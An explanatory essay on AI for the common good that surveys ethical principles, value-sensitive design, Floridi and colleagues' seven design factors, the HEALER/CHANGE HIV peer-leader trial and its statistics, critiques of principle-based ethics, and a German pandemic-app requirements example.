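# AI for the common good: turning the duty not to harm fundamental values into practice

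## What the common good asks of AI, and what counts as harm to fundamental values

"AI for the common good" is a loose name for projects and policies that use artificial intelligence, mostly software that learns patterns from data, to benefit a community and not only the system's owner or paying customers. Some projects predict septic shock in hospital patients, while others plan ranger patrols against poachers. The usual condition is that the system must not harm fundamental values. These are the moral values a system may not violate whatever its aim, chiefly autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, privacy and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it). Philosophers, doctors and human rights lawyers argued over most of these ideas long before anyone applied them to software, and one problem with the formula is that its terms have several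 meanings.

### Common good, social good and public interest

Roads, courts, public parks and clean air are standard examples of the common good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Common Good*, defines it as the facilities that a community's members provide for all members because they owe it to one another to care for certain interests they share. "Facilities" here includes freedom of speech and the system of property as well as bridges.

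The common good differs from total welfare because its definition rests on a relationship. A utilitarian looks for the action that yields the largest sum of pleasure over pain, whether the people affected are neighbours or strangers. The common good exists only among people who have obligations to each other as members of a group, and examples include a family's home and a university's academic freedom. It also differs from what economists call "public goods", such as national defence, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else and which nobody can stop others from enjoying. Support for the arts can belong to the common good even though many citizens never visit a museum.

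So an AI system could raise total welfare and still fail the common good, for instance by saving a city money while treating the residents of one district as suspects. Civil liberties are part of the common good, so a system that erodes them damages it. The duty not to harm fundamental values is therefore partly contained in the duty to serve the common good.

Philosophers disagree about how private interests bear on the common good. On a communal view, citizens deliberating about their institutions should set aside what they want as members of a profession or class and ask what they need as citizens. The encyclopedia compares them to a family whose house is on fire, where nobody should steer the hoses towards their own bedroom. On a distributive view, citizens belong to groups with competing claims, and the common good is the arrangement that settles those claims by some principle of fair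 division. Most disputes about biased algorithms are distributive in this sense, since they concern which group bears the errors.

AI research uses the label "social good" more often than "common good", though it is vaguer. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2019) examines how the main initiatives define it. The Data Science for Social Good summer programme described its projects as having "social impact", which is equally true of search engines and national surveillance programmes. In effect, the initiatives define social good by the domain (education, health, energy, transport) and the partner (a government or a nonprofit). The term tends to mean a benefit to particular people in need. A clear case is a program that helps a charity reach homeless young people with HIV education, which most of the community will never notice.

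The public interest adds a question of procedure. Theorists use the term differently, and some treat it as a synonym for the common good. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) follows those who hold that a public has to work out its interest issue by issue, through a fair and participatory process in which competing interests reach a compromise. On this account, whether a project is in the public interest depends on who took part in deciding that the problem needed solving and that AI was the way to solve it, as well as on the project's results. The paper's five criteria for public interest AI, taken from earlier research, accordingly include public justification and participation. The HIV program would count as social good if it worked, but it could count as being in the public interest only if the young people and others concerned had a real say in it.

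Berendt recalls that the authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century all claimed to act for some common good, and that their record discredited the idea that anyone can simply announce what it contains. That is one reason procedure matters. But procedure alone is not enough, because a majority can vote to strip a minority of its standing. Some constitutions therefore contain clauses that no majority may abolish. Fundamental values similarly limit what even a well-supported AI project may do to people.

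### The phrase in codes and in Catholic teaching

Professional bodies have adopted this language without settling much of the above. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, states in its revised code of ethics that the public good is "always the primary consideration" (ACM, 2018). Under the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference, superintelligence should be developed only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit all humanity. The principles also call for AI to benefit "as many people as possible", which is a different standard. Berendt objects that such wordings leave open who belongs to the collective and what to do when ideals conflict. ACM does somewhat better on the second point, because its code asks members to give more attention and priority to the less advantaged when the interests of groups conflict.

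The common good is also a central principle of Catholic social teaching, whose founding modern text is *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on capital and labour. On the letter's 135th anniversary, 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI. The stated subject of the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Here too, concern for the community goes together with limits on what anyone may do to a person.

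### Why a good aim is not enough

The most widely used definition of AI for social good comes from *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020). It covers the design, development and deployment of AI in ways that prevent, reduce or solve problems that harm human life or the natural world, or that enable socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. The definition is broad. Almost any useful system could meet at least one of these conditions, and "socially preferable" raises the question of whose preferences count. Floridi and colleagues reject a yes-or-no label as "needlessly reductive" and offer seven design factors for developers to consider.

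Their more important claim is that beneficence, the duty to bring benefit, is necessary for AI for social good but not sufficient, because new or amplified harms may "offset" the benefit. Their example is IBM's cancer-support software. Nobody disputed its aim of helping cancer patients, but its developers trained it on synthetic data and relied on US medical protocols, which do not apply everywhere. It made erroneous treatment suggestions, and doctors rejected it.

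However, "offset" suggests that benefits and harms can be weighed against each other, and that a large enough benefit can make up for a harm. Many people who insist on fundamental values mean to deny this.

### Five principles, and Europe's four

Defining harm requires a list of what a system can damage, and by 2018 there were too many such lists. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) groups all 47 principles from six prominent documents, including the Asilomar principles and a report by a House of Lords committee, under five headings. Four are the standard principles of bioethics, and the paper adds a fifth, explicability. The table lists them beside the four principles of the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which presented its guidelines in April 2019.

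| Principle | What it asks | EU expert group's term |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | AI should benefit people and the planet | (none) |
| Nonmaleficence | AI should not cause harm, including breaches of privacy and security | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | People keep the power to choose which decisions to delegate, and can take them back | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | AI should spread its benefits, avoid unfair discrimination and preserve solidarity | Fairness |
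| Explicability | Someone can explain how the system works, and someone answers for it | Explicability |

Floridi and Cowls insist that beneficence and nonmaleficence are distinct, though they may look like a single demand. A system that nobody switches on does no harm but also no good, while a screening program may help thousands of people and still expose the medical records of a few. Explicability differs from the other principles because it mainly supports them. People who cannot see what a system did cannot tell whether it did harm or whom to hold to account.

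The convergence proves less than the reduction from 47 to five suggests, as the documents themselves show.

On justice, the Asilomar principles call for shared prosperity, the Montreal Declaration for an end to discrimination, and a European ethics group for defending mutual assistance such as social insurance. A system could meet one of these demands while failing another. All six documents came from Western liberal democracies or initiatives with global scope, a limit that Floridi and Cowls acknowledge.

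The gap in the table's last column matters too. The EU group's four principles set out what developers should protect but include no instruction to pursue a benefit. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the group based the four principles on fundamental rights and also asked for technical and social robustness, because well-meant systems can cause harm by accident. ACM also recognises this risk and requires those responsible for an unintended harm to undo or reduce it as far as they can. Its code defines harm as any negative consequence, especially a significant and unjust one. Its examples include unjustified injury, disclosure of information, and damage to property, reputation or the environment.

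### Values and rights

The law protects many of these values as fundamental rights. The EU adopted its Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2000, and it became binding in 2009 (Popescu and Tolbaru, 2025). A designer who values privacy has a reason to collect less data, but a legal right to privacy also gives people a claim, enforceable in court, against whoever collects too much.

Ethics guidelines offer no such claim. The digital rights organisation Access Now noted in response to the EU group's text that such guidelines are always voluntary. *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection* (Moraes, 2026) adds that building ethical principles into a design leaves no settled way to balance them or resolve disputes. Law has procedures for both. But a right is worth little without a remedy, and OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* concedes that nobody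 yet clearly knew what an effective remedy for harm by AI would be.

Ethics is still needed alongside the law, because a lawful system can be a bad idea and values can guide a team on questions that no court has decided. Sartor's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* treats rights and social values as central to both law and ethics, which sometimes overlap and sometimes diverge. Values are more than soft preferences, and rights are not absolute barriers, since Article 52 of the Charter permits limits on them. Those limits must be provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be proportionate and necessary to an objective of general interest or to protecting the rights of others. A public body that invokes the common good to justify an intrusive system therefore has to show that the intrusion is necessary.

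### Values to promote and values to respect

Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the values of everyone affected by a technology and translating them into concrete design requirements. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel (2021) distinguish the values a design promotes from those it respects. A promoted value is the system's purpose, and designers try to achieve as much of it as they can. A respected value is usually a constraint that any acceptable version must meet.

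Their imaginary tax office wants software to pick out returns for extra scrutiny. Fraud detection is the value to be promoted, and freedom from bias is the value to be respected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office can inspect 1,000 returns. Program A would find 400 frauds, but it flags honest taxpayers from one minority three times as often as other honest taxpayers. Program B would find 350, with a ratio of 1.1. If the office has set a ceiling of 1.25 on this ratio, it rejects A even though A would find 50 more frauds. In symbols, with *F* for frauds found, *U* for the measure of unfairness and *c* for the ceiling, the office chooses the program with the highest *F* among those where *U* ≤ *c*.

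If the office had treated fairness as one more goal to promote, it would have maximised something like *F* − *λU*, where *λ* is the weight it gives to a unit of unfairness. Enough extra fraud detection could then always outweigh the bias, which is the kind of trade-off the word "offset" suggests. The two formulas can lead the office to choose different programs from the same data.

The distinction is easy to miss in practice. Umbrello and van de Poel suggest that the office could have its algorithm optimise for fairness as well as fraud detection. That may well reduce bias, but on its own it makes fairness part of the objective, to be traded off against everything else in it. The office would still need a ceiling and someone to check it.

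Checking is difficult because the program may learn bias from civil servants' past decisions even after the office removes ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can act as a proxy for it. The program may also develop a skewed pattern that no one intended and no one can see by inspecting the model. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want designers to keep monitoring a system after launch and to redesign it when necessary. They also warn of what others call ethics washing, in which a worthy goal makes a system seem legitimate even though it violates basic principles.

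Setting a limit still requires judgement. Any fraud detector will flag some honest people, so a limit of zero wrongful flags would rule out every detector and most human inspectors. Someone has to decide which errors count, how to compare them across groups, and how many are too many. The 1.25 in the example is arbitrary, and a real office should justify its number to the people it investigates. How can a team turn a word such as "fairness" into something it can build, measure and be held to?

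## Seven design factors for socially good AI

To learn what earlier projects got right and wrong, Floridi and colleagues searched five academic databases, including Scopus and Google Scholar, for AI projects aimed at social good, first in general terms and then field by field. The search ran from October 2018 to May 2019. They chose 27 projects, including some failures, and picked seven as the most representative. The seven include a model that predicts which students will struggle at school, a virtual teaching assistant, and a camera system that checks whether hospital staff clean their hands.

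They set out seven factors for designers to consider. Each has a best practice and serves at least one of the five principles. Beneficence does not appear in the table because they assume it in any project of this kind. The "receiver" is whoever gets the system's advice or feels its effects.

| Factor | Best practice | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and test them step by step on the way from the lab to the world | Nonmaleficence |
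| 2. Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Stop indicators that do not cause the problem from skewing the response; where appropriate, limit what people know about how inputs affect outputs | Nonmaleficence |
| 3. Receiver-contextualised intervention | Consult users and affected people, and let users ignore or change what the system proposes | Autonomy |
| 4. Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain at a level that suits the receiver, and by default let receivers know what the system is for | Explicability |
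| 5. Privacy protection and data subject consent | Keep to the level of consent that applies to the personal data | Nonmaleficence, autonomy |
| 6. Situational fairness | Take out variables and proxies with no bearing on the outcome, unless they serve inclusion, safety or another ethical aim | Justice |
| 7. Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people able to give meaning to things and make sense of them | Autonomy |

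The 27 projects are weaker evidence for this list than their number might suggest. Floridi and colleagues chose the seven main projects partly for their potential to corroborate the factors, so these cases illustrate the list but cannot really test it. They also did not score all 27 projects on each factor and compare the successes with the failures. Following one project closely is more informative, and the software that chose homeless young people to train as HIV educators has an unusually full record, including a trial.

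### Choosing peer leaders

Homeless young people in the United States have HIV rates up to ten times those of young people with stable housing, according to *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth experiencing homelessness* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020). One response is to train some homeless young people as peer leaders, who talk to their friends about testing and condoms. A shelter can train only three or four at a time, so it matters who is chosen. Public health programmes usually pick the most popular people.

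But popular people tend to have friends in common. Suppose Ana and Ben have eight friends each but share seven of them, while Cleo has five friends whom neither of them knows. Training Ana and Ben directly reaches nine people, while training Ana and Cleo reaches thirteen, even though Cleo has fewer friends than Ben.

HEALER, a program from the University of Southern California, made this kind of calculation for a whole network. In *POMDPs for Assisting Homeless Shelters*, Yadav, Chan and colleagues describe how it worked at Safe Place for Youth, a shelter in Los Angeles. Young people who enrolled gave a Facebook application access to their contact lists, and the application linked any two who were Facebook friends. A statistical technique then added likely friendships that Facebook had missed, each with a probability of being real. Every link also had a probability that an informed person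 would pass the message on. HEALER used this uncertain map to search for the groups to train, session by session, that would maximise the expected number of people informed by the end. After each session, staff asked the trainees about their friends, and the program updated the map before proposing the next group.

Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016), in *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*, followed 62 young people, 11 of whom became peer leaders. The share who had taken an HIV test in the previous six months rose from 57.9% to 82.4% after one month and was 76.3% after three. Condom use barely changed, from 63.9% to 65.8%. The pilot could show that the scheme was workable, but with no comparison group and only 38 people left at the last survey, it could not establish what caused the rise in testing.

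### Why a test can fail a system but never clear it

The first factor borrows the idea of falsifiability from the philosophy of science. A requirement is falsifiable if some test could show that the system does not meet it. The requirement that a system be safe is falsifiable because a single accident would refute it. But it covers every situation in which anyone will use the system. Floridi and colleagues point out that, to be certain the system meets it, developers would have to test in every possible context, which would make the testing as large as the deployment itself. Tests can therefore show that a system is untrustworthy, but never that it is trustworthy. Mathematical proof does not remove the problem, since it holds only under the assumptions of a model, and those may be wrong in the field.

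Passing tests still counts for something, because each one a system survives is a reason for somewhat more confidence. Floridi and colleagues turn this into a cycle with four steps:

1. Make sure that the most critical requirements and assumptions are falsifiable.
2. Test them in safe, protected settings.
3. If they survive, test in progressively wider settings, or test less critical requirements too.
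4. Throughout, be ready to halt or change the deployment as soon as hazards or other unwanted effects appear.

The HIV project did something similar, and an important assumption failed. In pilots at single centres, Wilder and colleagues found that some of the young people did not use Facebook, and that many who did were not friends there with the people they spent time with. Peer leaders also often missed training, sometimes because they had been arrested or had no money for the bus. A simulation would not have exposed the Facebook problem, because it takes the friendship map as given. The team went back to asking people about their friendships in person and designed its next program to allow for absences.

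The second factor concerns two dangers of prediction. People who know what a model measures can change the measurement without changing the thing it stands for. An indicator may also predict a problem without causing it. For example, low marks can signal that a student will drop out, but if the cause is trouble at home, extra lessons won't address it.

### Refusal, consent and fairness

Software can intervene too rarely to do much good, or so often that annoyed users abandon it. Floridi and colleagues recommend making interventions optional, and cite a program that reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take their medication. A patient can decline a prompt, and it comes back later. HEALER did well by this standard. *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters*, a 2016 account of the program's design, reports that staff could change its recommendations and that it then replanned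 around their choice. The early anti-poaching software, by contrast, could not offer a second route to a ranger who rejected the first. But the best practice gives users the right to modify an intervention, and HEALER's users were the staff. A young person could turn down an invitation to train, but had no comparable way to challenge not being invited.

The fifth factor, on privacy, is to respect the established threshold of consent, which presumes that the threshold is already settled. Levels of consent vary widely. A patient who reports a symptom to a doctor is assumed to consent to some use of the information, whereas informed consent covers a specific purpose, and "dynamic" consent lets people adjust their choices over time. In the HEALER pilot, participants agreed to take part and appeared in the network under a number, but the program also inferred friendships that nobody had disclosed.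 The factor leaves unclear whether consent to share a contact list extends to guesses about the contacts missing from it.

A change in design can sometimes remove such a conflict. The hand-hygiene researchers used depth images, which record shapes and distances without identifying faces. These images contain less visual detail, but the system still outperformed existing methods.

For situational fairness, designers need to distinguish cases where a trait should matter from those where it should not. Police data shaped by prejudice can lead a program to send officers back to the same districts, where new arrests then reinforce the prejudice. Ignoring a trait can also be a mistake. The virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who mentioned that they were expecting a baby but ignored women who mentioned the same thing. Deleting sensitive variables therefore does not always solve the problem,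 as Amsterdam found with a welfare-fraud algorithm.

In the HIV case, there may be no input variable to delete. The program scores each plan by the expected number of people informed, counting everyone equally. A small group with few ties to the rest adds little to the total, so a plan that leaves the whole group uninformed can still score highest. A team that inspected only the input variables would miss this unfairness, because it would come from the objective. A limit like the one in the tax-office example would prevent it, such as a minimum share of each group that any acceptable plan must reach.

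The seventh factor, semanticisation, means giving meaning to something. Floridi and colleagues discuss software that predicts from past cases how courts will interpret the word "violation". If lawyers used it to define the word, judges could no longer revise the meaning in new circumstances. Floridi and colleagues prefer software that takes over routine tasks, such as reminders, so that a carer has more time for the patient. Peer education fits this fairly well, because the program selects people and leaves the conversations to them. Still, "do not hinder" is hard to turn into a requirement that a test could show to be unmet, which is what the first factor calls for.

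### Three ways to explain a choice

An engineer looking for a fault and a social worker deciding whom to invite need different explanations of the same decision. Floridi and colleagues call the vocabulary and amount of detail chosen for an explanation its "level of abstraction", and describe three levels that the HEALER team considered.

At the first level, the program would give its utility calculations, or how much good it expected from choosing one young person over another. Shelter staff might misunderstand these figures or find them irrelevant, and the figures mostly show that the program picked the option with the highest score. The second level was the network of friendships. Staff assumed that the best-connected people were the right ones to train, but the best group often includes people with fewer connections. A picture of the network could therefore make a good choice look like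 an error. The third level left out the calculations and justified the choice in terms staff already used, such as how central someone was. Floridi and colleagues, who call this level "pedagogic purpose", report that the team chose it after testing several kinds of explanation with users.

The project's own papers differ from this account. Yadav and colleagues report that staff mostly liked HEALER but found the choices themselves counter-intuitive, because staff picked young people by popularity. The team was still planning to explain the choices and had only built an online game to study how people choose. Yadav's (2019) thesis proposal, *Influence Maximization for Social Good*, still lists an explanation system under future work and calls shelter officials' reluctance a big impediment to using the software.

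*Explanations Systems for Influential Maximizations Algorithms* (Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a test with about 200 online workers rather than shelter staff. Each worker saw an artificial network of 20 people, picked two of them to spread a message, received an explanation of why HEALER's pair was better, and tried again. Short explanations named one feature and a threshold, for example that the pair should have more than nine connections. With these, 36% of workers met the threshold on their second attempt, compared with 24% of those who received no explanation. Long explanations that listed several features were worse than no explanation, and only 4.6% of the workers who read them succeeded.

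So brevity helps, although most workers failed even with the short version. A more serious difficulty is that the explanations were meant to "justify" HEALER's choices rather than explain them, a distinction the HEALER team drew itself. A correct explanation would have described the utility calculations, while a justification only had to avoid contradicting the official's intuition. The 2017 system therefore drew its explanations from a separate, simpler model trained to tell HEALER's answers from others. Its formal definition also assumes that the user's preferred choice is wrong.

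A shelter worker may know that two young people fell out last week, so her choice could be better than the program's. An explanation that assumes the program's choice is better can persuade her, but it doesn't help her find the program's mistake. Floridi and colleagues ask for arguments that are "rationally and suitably persuasive". If explanations are meant to protect the receiver's autonomy, "rationally" matters more than "suitably".

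### What the trial found

The larger trial used CHANGE, a successor to HEALER. Instead of relying on Facebook, social workers asked about a fifth of the participants who their contacts were. They picked half of these people at random, and the other half by choosing a random friend of each person in the first half. People with many friends are named more often by others, so the second half tended to include well-connected people who could reveal much of the network.

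CHANGE also had to work without a known value for *p*, the probability that one person passes the message to another. Let *f*(*S*, *p*) be the number of people whom a set of peer leaders *S* is expected to inform at a given *p*, and OPT(*p*) the highest such number for any set of that size. CHANGE searched for the set with the largest worst-case value of *f*(*S*, *p*) / OPT(*p*). Suppose one set achieves 95% of the best possible result if people talk a lot but 50% if they talk little, while another achieves 80% and 75%. CHANGE would select the second set because its worst result is better.

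Wilder and colleagues enrolled 713 young people over two years at three drop-in centres in a large US city. In the first arm of the trial, CHANGE selected the peer leaders; in the second, the team selected the people with the most connections; and in the third, the team only observed. Each centre hosted each arm once, six months apart, because most clients leave within about six months. The peer leaders, about 15% of participants, received about four hours of training and then had three months to spread the message.

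The two outcomes were anal sex without a condom and vaginal sex without a condom in the previous month. The table gives odds ratios against the observation-only arm, adjusted for demographics and earlier behaviour, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of the risky behaviour, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | CHANGE | Most-connected peers |
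|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) |
| Vaginal sex without a condom | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.04) | 0.88 (0.62 to 1.23) |

Only one of the four results is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it corresponds to 31% lower odds, not 31% fewer people. Wilder and colleagues' table compares each method with observation alone, although they conclude that CHANGE was substantially more effective than the standard method. For anal sex, the ratio between the two methods' estimates is about 0.86. They give no confidence interval for that ratio, and the intervals for the separate estimates overlap heavily. For vaginal sex, *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence* (2020) found a change over time but no difference between the arms. The evidence that the software beat observation alone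 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat the standard method of picking popular people. CHANGE may also have worked faster, since most of the improvement in its arm came within a month, which is useful in a population that moves on quickly.

The trial's design adds further doubt. The team had to assign whole groups to a method because peer influence spreads through a group. Each arm had three groups, so a peculiarity of one group could be mistaken for an effect of the method. Of the 713 participants, 245 (34%) missed the one-month survey, 300 (42%) missed the three-month survey and 180 (25%) missed both, though Wilder and colleagues found no significant link between dropping out and risky behaviour. The trial did not measure HIV infections, and all outcomes were self-reported. Wilder and colleagues expect any bias in the answers to affect every arm equally, but people who have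 been told for three months to use condoms may be more willing to say they use them.

The trial did not measure respect for fundamental values either, though the team's experience bears on two of the factors. Responding directly to the call for explainable systems, Wilder and colleagues report that in their experience neither explainability nor a simple method was a first-order requirement. The program instead needed to deal with the outside world in a simple, robust way. They had dropped a more sophisticated interviewing scheme because each interview depended on the one before, so one missing person could hold up everything. Shelters may still need explanations, however, because researchers ran the trial, whereas the reluctant officials in Yadav's account would have had to run the program themselves.

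The experience supports Floridi and colleagues' view on transparent purposes. Participants were much more willing to name their contacts when researchers explained that a computer program would use the information to choose peer leaders.

### Hiding the rules or explaining them

The second factor requires designers to limit, where appropriate, what people know about how inputs affect outputs, while the fourth requires them to explain the system. Both can apply to the same system. Floridi and colleagues commend the student-risk model for using concepts that school officials know, such as grade averages. They also quote the data scientist Rayid Ghani, who warns that if a school judges teachers by how many of their students a similar model scores as high-risk, teachers who know that maths grades drive the score can inflate those grades. The scores then improve, but the model no longer flags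 the students who need help.

Keeping the formula secret would protect the prediction, but a student with a mistaken score could then not find out the reason for it or contest it. A school could explain each student's score to the family and withhold the formula, though explanations given to enough families will reveal much of it. It is probably better to stop judging teachers by the score, because that removes the motive to cheat and lets the school explain the scores openly.

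Ghani's other example is a police officer who has used force twice in 80 days and is careful for another ten, until the count returns to zero. Such a system is meant, at least partly, to produce that restraint. Knowledge of the rules does less damage when people can improve a score only by improving their behaviour, which is another reason to prefer causal indicators.

Participants in the HIV trial also had a small motive to cheat. Peer leaders received $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in, so someone who knew how the selection worked might have exaggerated their friendships. The team explained the selection anyway and got fuller answers. People under investigation for fraud gain much more by evading a detector, so the risks of explaining how it works could well outweigh the benefits.

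Floridi and colleagues offer no formula for such conflicts. They say the seven factors are not a checklist, and that considering all of them carefully is necessary for socially good AI but not sufficient. A team may set a factor aside only for a "clear, demonstrable, and morally defensible reason". Requiring designers to justify this is stricter than letting them weigh the factors freely, but weaker than an absolute limit, since a good enough reason can override even privacy or fairness.

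Floridi and colleagues leave open who should judge the reason, beyond suggesting that the process should be at least somewhat participatory. If the developer judges its own reasons, the condition excludes very little. An ethics board could judge them instead. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a board could interpret a company's principles in general or rule on whether a particular project breaks them. This would reduce risk more if the rulings were binding and the principles were public, and less if the principles were mainly a public relations tool.

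### Can principles guarantee anything?

Mittelstadt (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, published the year before the seven factors. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles or values for AI. AI ethics shares four principles with bioethics, but Mittelstadt argues that these principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks.

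Doctors share the aim of protecting patients' health and owe patients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put their interests first. AI companies owe that duty to their shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history and codes that it revised after atrocities and scandals, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and have no common account of what a good developer does. Medicine's ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies have had generations to turn principles into daily practice, and AI has no proven equivalent. Doctors who violate the standards can face professional and legal sanctions, but AI development has no robust system of this kind.

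Mittelstadt adds that agreement on principles may be superficial, as the different requirements listed under "justice" in the six documents suggest. Each step from a principle to a norm, and from a norm to a technical requirement, involves a new moral decision that needs its own justification, because consensus on the principle does not provide one.

The best practices of Floridi and colleagues partly supply a method. A team can follow the four-step deployment cycle, and an outsider could check whether it had done so. Most of the other practices remain, in Mittelstadt's terms, mid-level norms. A team told to "remove irrelevant variables" must still decide whether a postcode is irrelevant, and people may disagree about exactly that. None of the best practices creates a duty to affected people or a penalty for ignoring them.

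The HIV project did have such safeguards, but they came from the institutions of medical research and social work. A research ethics board approved the procedures, and participants gave informed consent. The social workers on the team had been offering services at the centres for ten years, and a community advisory board met regularly. One of the framework's own model cases therefore supports Mittelstadt's objection.

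Later work has mostly repeated the diagnosis. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that ethics frameworks have changed how people design AI, but it cites Mittelstadt's paper for this, so it is hardly independent confirmation. More usefully, it reports surveys in which developers generally understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but said they were under pressure to put performance and innovation first, as one would expect where no professional duty counters that pressure. According to *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), frameworks still rarely give operational detail on selecting data, aligning models or monitoring them after release.

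Companies have added risk management, benchmarks and incident reporting. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) acknowledges the benefits of these programmes but relays a warning that talk of "responsibility" can replace accountability. The EU's AI Act now imposes enforceable duties on some developers and deployers, though none is as broad as a doctor's duty to a patient.

Defenders of principles reply that critics expect the wrong thing of them. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that principles, unlike rules, leave room for judgement about what to do, and that each community has to work its principles into standards and rules. This is a fair answer to the complaint that principles are vague, but not to Mittelstadt's point that AI developers hardly form a community of that kind. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) proposes going beyond principles altogether, because they conflict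 without indicating which takes precedence and neglect traditions such as utilitarian and duty-based ethics. But those traditions also conflict with each other, and a team that adopts one still has to defend the choice to people who reject it.

*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) questions the idea of translating principles into AI practice. It argues that AI ethicists "discover" norms which the fields that use AI developed long ago, and that a new system should be held to the norms already in force where it operates. The HIV project, which worked under the rules of health research from the start, shows how this can succeed. The advice is less helpful where the existing practice is itself unjust, as in the policing example, or where a system does something that no established field has rules for. In those cases, a team still has to derive requirements from values by its own reasoning.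 Umbrello and van de Poel accordingly use the seven factors as norms within value-sensitive design, as an intermediate step between the values and the finished specification.

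## A German pandemic app, from values to design requirements

On 7 April 2020 Germany's federal agency for disease control, the Robert Koch Institute, asked people with smartwatches or fitness bands to share their readings. Its app, Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), collected users' resting pulse, sleep, activity levels and postcode, and the institute planned to publish a map of possible infections down to postcode level. Umbrello and van de Poel later used the app to show how a team can turn an abstract value into a specification. Security researchers examined the app within two weeks of its release, so we can test the method by comparing the requirements it produces with the faults the researchers found.

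### Three inquiries and a hierarchy

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed value-sensitive design around three kinds of inquiry, which designers can carry out in any order and repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual inquiry, they work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what they mean. In the empirical inquiry, they question and observe the people concerned. In the technical inquiry, they examine how existing technology supports or damages the values and how a new design could do better. For a fitness-data app, conceptual work might distinguish privacy as keeping a donor's name secret from privacy as the donor's control over the readings. Interviews could show which kind of privacy donors care about, and a technical review could show which kind the planned servers allow.

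Designers disagree about where the list of values should come from. Friedman and colleagues proposed thirteen values for information systems, including human welfare, privacy, courtesy and calmness. Critics would rather ask the people involved. Umbrello and van de Poel see weaknesses in both approaches. A fixed list may omit a value that matters in a particular case, while interviewers may overlook an important group or talk to people who cannot put their concerns into words. People also value things that have no ethical weight. For AI, Umbrello and van de Poel recommend starting from the EU expert group's four principles and adding any other values that designers find through their inquiry.

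The value hierarchy, which van de Poel introduced in 2013, is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm here is a property or capability that the technology should have to support a value. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) gives privacy as an example. In one setting, people may take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to erase their data. Designers could then implement consent with an explicit opt-in and confidentiality with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read.

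Each item in the diagram is there "for the sake of" the one above it. It may be a means to the higher item, contribute to it, make it possible or remove an obstacle to it. None of these links is a logical deduction, so two people can agree about privacy and still disagree about whether an opt-in is enough. They can use the diagram to find the step where they disagree.

### Why a learning system needs more than one pass

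Drawing the hierarchy, building to it and checking the result is less reliable with machine learning than with conventional software, because part of the system's behaviour comes from data and not from the design. Umbrello and van de Poel call the resulting bias *emergent* when it arises unforeseen from the way the system learned, and *opaque* when people cannot readily detect it by inspecting the system.

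Umbrello and van de Poel's imaginary tax office would run this risk even if its program learned from which inspections uncovered fraud rather than from inspectors' past decisions. The office could translate "freedom from bias" into sensible requirements and still end up with a biased program. They say such a system "disembodies" the values its designers put into it.

They respond by placing the seven design factors at the middle level of the hierarchy, as norms. Stepwise testing addresses emergent bias. The factors on explanation and on human meaning address opacity, and may sometimes require designers to avoid a machine-learning technique altogether. They also extend the work over the system's whole life, in four phases:

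1. **Context analysis.** The team studies the setting, including the social and political norms that shape how people there understand a value.
2. **Value identification.** The values to promote come from a source such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the values to respect come mainly from the EU group's principles, and the context may add others.
3. **Design requirements.** The team turns promoted values into goals and respected values into limits.
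4. **Prototyping.** The team tests the system on a small scale, then in wider trials, and keeps monitoring after launch. An unexpected effect on a value starts a new round.

The trials have to cover people's behaviour as well as the software. Engineers can check in a laboratory whether an app deletes old data on time, but not whether its users will become careless about keeping their distance.

### From nonmaleficence to requirements

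Umbrello and van de Poel work through one value, nonmaleficence, for Corona Datenspende. They translate it into two norms, situational fairness and privacy protection with consent, and then into the requirements in the table's first four rows. They link the app's purpose to the UN goal of good health and well-being but derive no requirement from it, so the last row is only an illustration.

| Value | Norm | Requirement | Goal or limit |
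|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | Privacy and consent | Clear terms of use, built into the app's interface | Limit |
| Nonmaleficence | Privacy and consent | Pseudonyms in place of donors' identities | Limit |
| Nonmaleficence | Situational fairness | A way for donors to correct and erase their data | Limit |
| Nonmaleficence | Situational fairness | No data sets that could produce bias concerning lower-income neighbourhoods | Limit |
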